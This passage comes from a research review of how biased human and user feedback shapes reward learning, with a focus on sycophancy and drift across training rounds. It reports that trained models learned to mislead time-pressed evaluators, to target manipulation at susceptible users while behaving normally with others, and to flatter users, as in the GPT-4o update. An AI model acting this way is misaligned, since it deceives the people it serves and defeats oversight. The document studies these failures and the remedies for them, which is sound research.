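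| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

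The trained models had learned to select or invent evidence and to build consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, but commercial labellers often work under time pressure too.

Asking more people, the usual remedy, also fails when training makes wrong answers persuasive enough to mislead most of them. Suppose five labellers independently judge a wrong answer by majority vote. If each has a 41% chance of approving it, the majority rejects it about 67% of the time, compared with 59% for one labeller. If training raises each labeller's chance of approving it to 65%, the majority rejects it only about 23% of the time, compared with 35% for one labeller. Majority voting can fail in a similar way when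 the labels secretly come from the same chatbot.

A model trained on users' feedback can also learn whom to mislead. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Filtering out bad examples with AI judges, or adding further safety training, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

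The 2% result arises because the reward depends on the prompt. If manipulation earns a higher rating only from susceptible users, a model that manipulated everyone would lose reward on the other 98%. A model that can recognise susceptible users from what they write avoids that loss by manipulating only them. Average ratings and random spot checks then reveal little, because most conversations are normal. The experiment used simulated users, so it shows that the incentive can produce targeting but not how often this happens in real products.

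### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

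OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users can favour more agreeable answers.

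Changes that are harmless separately can together make training favour flattery. Suppose the original reward scores a correction 0.4 higher than a flattering answer, and two changes each shift the difference by 0.25 towards flattery. Either change alone leaves the correction ahead by 0.15, but both together put flattery ahead by 0.1, so training starts to favour it. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights or the results of removing each change, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

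Before release, offline evaluations found no serious problem, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk. It released the model despite the testers' doubts because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

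The update trained the model partly on users' ratings, and the A/B tests also measured users' ratings, along with their choices and patterns of use. The tests were therefore not independent evidence that the new reward was sound. If people rate flattering answers higher, a more flattering model can do well on both the reward and the tests.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation) late that night and began restoring the previous model on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The later account added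 that behavioural problems could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and that OpenAI would add sycophancy tests to the process.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that users' ratings may be riskier than labellers' judgements because a user who states a false belief is likely to favour a reply that agrees with it. A separate labeller may not share the belief. The researchers haven't tested this conjecture.

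### Remedies for biased judgements

#### Removing known shortcuts

If developers know which features mislead a reward model, they can penalise it for relying on them. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, measured features such as length and variety of vocabulary with simple rules, and had GPT-4o rate others, including sycophancy. One part of their training loss penalises any correlation between these features and the reward:

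extra loss = λ Σ corr(r, f_j)²

Here f_j is the measurement of feature j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A second part reduces the influence of differences in these features between the two answers in a pair. On a test set, the resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while a standard model's scores correlated strongly with length and less strongly with the other two.

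Accuracy improved less. On RewardBench, a test of text reward models, the model scored 87.8%, compared with 83.6% for a standard reward model of the same size and 87.0% for the best earlier method listed. On the harder RM-Bench, it averaged 71.0%, less than a point above the next-best model. On that benchmark's most difficult comparisons, it scored 46.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

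The method can remove only the shortcuts on its list, and it may also remove useful information. For example, a good reward should correlate somewhat with agreeing with the user, since users are often right. The researchers' list also included helpfulness, which a reward model for an assistant should presumably reward.

Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower penalty that applies only when an answer agrees with a false claim. They prove that the smallest sufficient penalty keeps sycophancy at the reference model's level while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the receipt example, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for agreeing answers cancels their advantage and keeps agreement at 20%. The proof assumes a reliable way to detect false claims and agreement with them, but a real detector would make errors that training could exploit. The researchers haven't tested this penalty,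 although they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

#### Changing who judges and how

Using more varied labellers helps more with unrepresentative data than with persuasive but misleading answers, because an argument that misleads people from every group will also win approval from a more representative panel. Community Alignment shows almost no preference for agreement, which is encouraging, but that dataset also used deliberately varied answers, and nobody has yet shown that training on it produces a less sycophantic model than training on the other two datasets.

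Giving evaluators more time and better tools addresses persuasion more directly. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the correct answers came from people who had read the same passages without a time limit. The hurried evaluators could therefore have avoided their mistakes with more time, but this would make labelling much slower. Sharma and colleagues also recommend assisting labellers and combining the judgements of more people, though combining judgements helps only when most people judge correctly.

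#### Writing the principles down

Written principles can tell a judge to favor truth over agreement, but their effect depends on the wording. Sharma and colleagues added a user's explicit request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. Using this version to pick the best of several answers led to less sycophancy than using the ordinary one. On the hardest misconceptions, even with 4,096 answers from a deliberately sycophantic model to choose from, the ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

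Principles can also introduce a bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting users' factual errors. The team trained 3-billion-parameter models on rubrics for 20 such qualities and on rubrics for their opposites. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the desirable qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% for a neutral judge.

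The difference is small, and the researchers had chosen the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Randomly chosen qualities had effects in both directions. The experiment still shows why developers need to test a rubric's effects and not rely on its title alone. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its written principles explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it.

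### Judgements about images and video

All these experiments on labellers' biases used text. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies of sycophancy in multimodal assistants, but note that such evaluations measure the behaviour without identifying its cause. These evaluations can't show whether an assistant accepts a user's wrong reading of a photo because labellers rewarded agreement or because it reads photos poorly.

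Multimodal benchmarks also tend to remove useful disagreement between labellers. Multimodal RewardBench 2 and Omni-Reward both discarded examples because labellers disagreed about them. This gives a cleaner test of accuracy but hides how often people want different things from a picture.

Image generators trained on the human-preference model HPS produced over-saturated pictures, which is indirect evidence that people tend to choose vivid colours when they compare two images. The reward model may have exaggerated that preference, so the pictures don't show how strong it was among the judges.

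The longer an answer about an image takes to check, the more easily it can probably mislead a labeller. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had the evidence in front of them, but only three minutes to search about 5,000 tokens of text. A labeller can check the total on a clear receipt in seconds, so a persuasive argument for $21.50 is unlikely to mislead them. Checking a claim about an hour of video is more like searching the passage. If the reward model also relied on a text-only shortcut, a confident description of the wrong scene would be even harder to correct.

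## Drift over repeated rounds and how it is caught

Drift is change that builds up over rounds in a direction nobody chose. A model's outputs shape the data used to train its successor, so a small bias in one round becomes the starting point for the next.

### How a small preference compounds

Suppose a chatbot gives agreeable and plain answers equally often. Users approve 60% of the agreeable answers and 50% of the plain ones, and the developer uses these approval rates as the reward. With β = 0.1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by exp((0.6 − 0.5)/0.1), or about 2.72. What happens after the first round depends on the reference model:

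| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable share, latest model as reference | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Agreeable share, original model as reference | 50% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Overall approval, latest model as reference | 55% | 57% | 59% | 60% |

With the latest model as reference, a developer who tracked only approval would see a small improvement every round, while plain answers almost disappeared.

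The example assumes that there are only two kinds of answer, the developer measures approval without error, and training reaches the exact optimum. It also assumes that approval rates stay the same however common agreeable answers become, although users might tire of them. Using the log-odds of approval as the reward, instead of the approval rate, would widen the gap between the scores and speed up the drift.

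In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result for a method closely related to DPO. They also consider a reference that blends the latest model with the original. In the example, the agreeable share would settle at 88% if the two models' log-probabilities were weighted equally. With 90% of the weight on the latest model, the share would pass 99.9%, so giving the original a small weight makes little practical difference.

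*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that, when the preference signal is correct, each round that uses the latest model as the reference brings the model closer to the best one. A fixed reference can hold training back. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) considers image questions that the original model almost never answers correctly. Once the model moves away from the original, the DPO loss on a preference pair for such a question can become tiny, and the model then learns almost nothing from it. But when the reference is updated each round, a bias learned from noisy preferences becomes part of the next round's objective, as *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out.

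### Four sources of drift

#### The model

Researchers have measured drift most directly in the model itself. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave small open models traits such as superstitious optimism, then trained them repeatedly with DPO. To imitate users who always favour the newest style, they took the preferred answers from the previous cycle's model and the rejected ones from the original.

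Traits grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the latest model and used it as the reference. They mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the original model. These results match the two cases in the table. The researchers fixed the preferences in advance, so the experiment can't show how strongly real users push a model in one direction.

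#### The reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that when a reward model overrates a kind of answer, retraining it on fresh labels can reinforce the error instead of correcting it. In their simulations, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality.

They propose adjusting each answer's score for the way the reward model is changing. The simplest version is:

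adjusted score = r_t(x, y) + γ [r_t(x, y) − r_(t−1)(x, y)]

Here r_t is the latest reward model, r_(t−1) is the previous one, and γ sets the strength of the correction. If new labels lower the score of an answer with an invented tip from 1.0 to 0.7, the previous reward model probably overrated that answer, so the correction lowers the score further.

In a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model and an AI labeller, a version of this correction for paired answers won 242 comparisons against standard training, lost 201 and tied 374. Another version, which used the labeller's preferences to calculate the correction, won 440 and lost 256. These comparisons came at the end of training, so they don't show whether the standard model got worse from round to round.

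Wolf and colleagues found that the gap between the reward model and the simulated labeller narrowed, but in every round it widened again once training had taken the model far from its starting point. The average scores partly hid this widening. Drift in the reward model is therefore possible but not inevitable, and the evidence comes from simulated labellers.

#### The users who remain and their prompts

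The average approval rate can change when the mix of users changes, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half of users approve 80% of agreeable answers and the other half approve 40%, for an average of 60%. If a fifth of the remaining users in the second group leave after each round, the average reaches 66% after three rounds.

Prompts can change in the same way. People who find that a model misreads receipts may stop uploading them, which leaves less data for fixing the problem. So far, this source of drift is supported mainly by reasoning. Meta found that users who gave more hearts were more likely to stay, which is consistent with it but is only a correlation.

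#### People's standards

People may also come to prefer what they see most often. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models this by moving users' preferences slightly towards the average output after each round. The researchers tested this on an image generator with simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes. Each round, the users selected 5,000 of 10,000 images to train the next version. Aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the images to more than 95% in 20 rounds.

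The users favoured aeroplanes from the start, and their preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the generator's output each round. Fixed preferences would probably have produced a similar result, so the experiment is better evidence about selection than about changing preferences.

Wei and colleagues also cite research in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's opinions, which is evidence from real people for the first half of the loop. The whole loop is harder to observe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looks for it in a year of conversations between 167,062 people and a ChatGPT mirror site, treating a loss of diversity in users' concepts as an early sign. That diversity could also fall because different people started using the site.

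### How repeated training loses diversity

Training a model on its own text affects diversity differently from training it on preferences. Copying without selection loses information, and earlier studies cited by Roe and colleagues found that it reduces quality and variety. Such copying doesn't usually strengthen a particular trait. When Roe and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned the original model on the previous model's answers, traits mostly persisted or faded. In a version that used free-form documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs.

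The exceptions were hard to reproduce. One model became steadily more superstitious after starting from 24 examples of the trait, but with 26, the trait almost disappeared. Ten repeats of the 24-example run with different random seeds all failed to reproduce the growth. The model in the original run also ended up answering mostly in emojis, a fault that would be easy to notice.

Selecting which outputs to retrain on makes a model drift in a consistent direction. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that retraining only on outputs people picked raises the average reward and shrinks its variance towards zero. The model can keep producing different answers only if people like them equally.

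Preference training can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues prove that when the latest model serves as the reference and preferences rank the answers consistently, probability eventually concentrates on the top answer. If preferences form a cycle, such as detailed answers over brief ones, brief over funny and funny over detailed, the model may never settle. They found both patterns in simulations based on human ratings of real answers, though each simulation included only four answers.

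However, a loss of variety is not a reliable warning of drift. In the DPO experiments by Roe and colleagues, the models' word choices at first became less predictable as the trait grew. Variety fell only in runs where the text became much less coherent.

One remedy is to keep adding outside data. The generator tested by Wei and colleagues kept all ten kinds of image at similar levels when original photographs made up 90% of each training batch. When photographs made up only a third of the batch, adding more of four kinds at risk kept each of the four above 8% of the output. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes another remedy, alternating between conflicting rewards. In the chatbot example, a round that favoured plain answers by the same margin would bring the share of agreeable answers back from 73% to 50%.

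### When a small model improves and when it decays

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed small models through 127 simulated runs of up to a year. Each day, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks and simulated users reacted. A judge chose which attempts the model would learn from. Each night, supervised fine-tuning on these "lessons" updated a small set of added weights while the base model stayed fixed.

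Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that matches a request. The table shows average scores out of 100 on fixed test tasks after 14 days:

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Score |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model's own judgement | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgement, given the user's words | 23.1 |
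| Nothing (no learning) | 14.2 |

Models that judged their own work improved quickly and then declined. Their average was 55 after a week, close to the 62 of models trained on true outcomes, but later fell to 27. In separate year-long runs, models that also received the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6 and finished the year at 5. Changing the design of the added weights did not prevent the decline. The only year-long run that used true outcomes finished at 61.

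The scores mostly measure whether the model learned to complete a purchase. It bought something in 19% of test tasks before training and 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. "Collapse" here means the model stopped buying.

#### Polite users

Kongsilp then used a separate AI model to interpret users' reactions and kept it fixed throughout each run, so training could not change how it interpreted them. With users who reacted plainly, the model's first version led to an average score of 40 after 14 days, from at most seven lessons per run.

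The second version was unreliable with more realistic users. When the shopping model failed to buy anything, some users thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader misclassified this as success. Three of five runs trained on one to three of these failures as if they were successes on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

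The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it wrongly counted cases where users gave up or complained politely as successes 1.0% of the time, down from 15.8%. This was not an independent test, because Kongsilp had built the third version after seeing the second fail with the same simulated users.

Four of the five runs with the third version scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 for models trained on true outcomes. Too few lessons might explain the decline, but Kongsilp did not test this by limiting the true-outcome runs to the same number.

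#### Customers who couldn't check the result

The last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which success depends on a database the customer can't see. The models practised airline and retail tasks for 30 days, but not telecom. The table shows the share of test tasks completed before and after:

| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
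| 1.7 billion, user reactions | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |
| 0.6 billion, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% |
| 0.6 billion, user reactions | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% |

The reader interpreted the customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures that the customers hadn't noticed. The larger model's overall score fell from 23% to 4%. With correct lessons based on true outcomes, it still fell from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded most often, so training may have narrowed its skills. Each row averages only three runs, and changes of less than about 10 points could be due to chance.

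Across 97 two-week shopping runs, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures. The first night gives clearer evidence, since the models all started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of these ended between 0 and 3. Twelve of the other 13 ended at 28 or higher, and the exception never learned anything.

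The simulated users and very small models limit how far these results apply. Self-evaluation may be more accurate in larger models, but a model of any size cannot use a user's reaction to recover information the user didn't have.

### Checks between rounds

Comparing the new model with the current one before release can miss drift, because the people judging them may have changed along with the model.

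#### A fixed test set judged by people

Developers can test every version of the model on the same fixed set of prompts. They can also mix in unlabeled answers from older models. If those answers now receive different grades than before, the judges' standards have changed.

Small declines are hard to detect this way. With 400 prompts and a score near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 points, so a loss of one point per round may go unnoticed for several rounds. The test also covers only the tasks it includes. In Kongsilp's experiment, the largest fall after learning from true outcomes was in telecom, and a test of only the practised tasks would have missed it.

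#### Labellers outside the loop

Outside labellers, who neither use the product nor supply its training data, are less affected by changes in the user base. If their ratings fall while users' approval rises, the developer should investigate. They can also check evidence that users lack, such as the customer-service database. But they may share users' preference for agreement, and they can misjudge what a user wanted.

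#### Comparison with older versions

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide slow change. If the developer allowed the share of agreeable answers to rise by up to five points per round, it could go from 50% to 95% in nine rounds without breaking the limit. Comparing the latest model with the original would reveal the whole rise, but only if the developer counted agreeable answers. A vote on overall quality could favour the drifted model, since users approve of it more often.

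#### Tests for named behaviours

Roe and colleagues recommend tracking undesirable traits that raters tend to like, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging. Simple counts, such as words per sentence, can also help. In their DPO experiments, sentences became much shorter while an AI judge's coherence scores stayed fairly high. Such tests miss any behaviour that nobody has listed, and even known risks can be left out, as sycophancy was before the GPT-4o update.

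#### Delayed outcomes

A returned purchase or a cancelled booking can reveal a failure that the user didn't notice at the time. Kongsilp suggests learning from such actions because they are less affected by politeness. But the evidence may arrive late. With a five-hour update cycle like Cursor's, a fault that takes a week to appear could persist through more than 30 updates. Outcomes also have other causes, since people sometimes return exactly what they asked for, and many conversations have no later outcome to measure.

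#### A rule for rejecting an update

Bad results are harder to excuse when developers set the limits before seeing them. For example, a developer might reject any update whose share of agreeable responses is more than 10 percentage points above the original model's. In the chatbot example, this rule would block the first update.

Early rejection matters because Wolf and colleagues found that badly over-optimised models did not recover even when the next round started from a blend of old and new weights. The rule should cover the worst answers as well as the average.

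Too many tests can cause false alarms. If 20 independent tests each wrongly fail a sound update 5% of the time, 64% of sound updates will fail at least one. Repeating a failed test on new prompts can distinguish a real fault from bad luck. After rejecting an update, the developer may also need to restore the old reward model, and users who left during the trial may not return.

### Why a reused test set becomes a target

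A test can lose its value even if its prompts never enter the training data. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good updates, and chance moves each score by about 2.5 points. The highest score will be about 3.8 points too high on average. If the developer releases that update and builds on it, the next model may inherit whatever traits happened to suit those prompts. Repeating the selection every round can increase the effect.

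When developers see a task fail, they might collect more labels for it or change the reward until the test score recovers. This can fix the model's responses to the test prompts without fixing its responses to similar requests elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe a related problem in training, where a model and its evaluator adapt to each other and come to share blind spots.

To limit overfitting to the test prompts, developers can reserve some prompts for rare use and replace others each round. Saved older models need to answer the new prompts too, because the new set may be easier or harder. If the current model beats the original by eight points on the old prompts but only three on new ones of the same kind, much of the apparent progress may come from overfitting to the old prompts.
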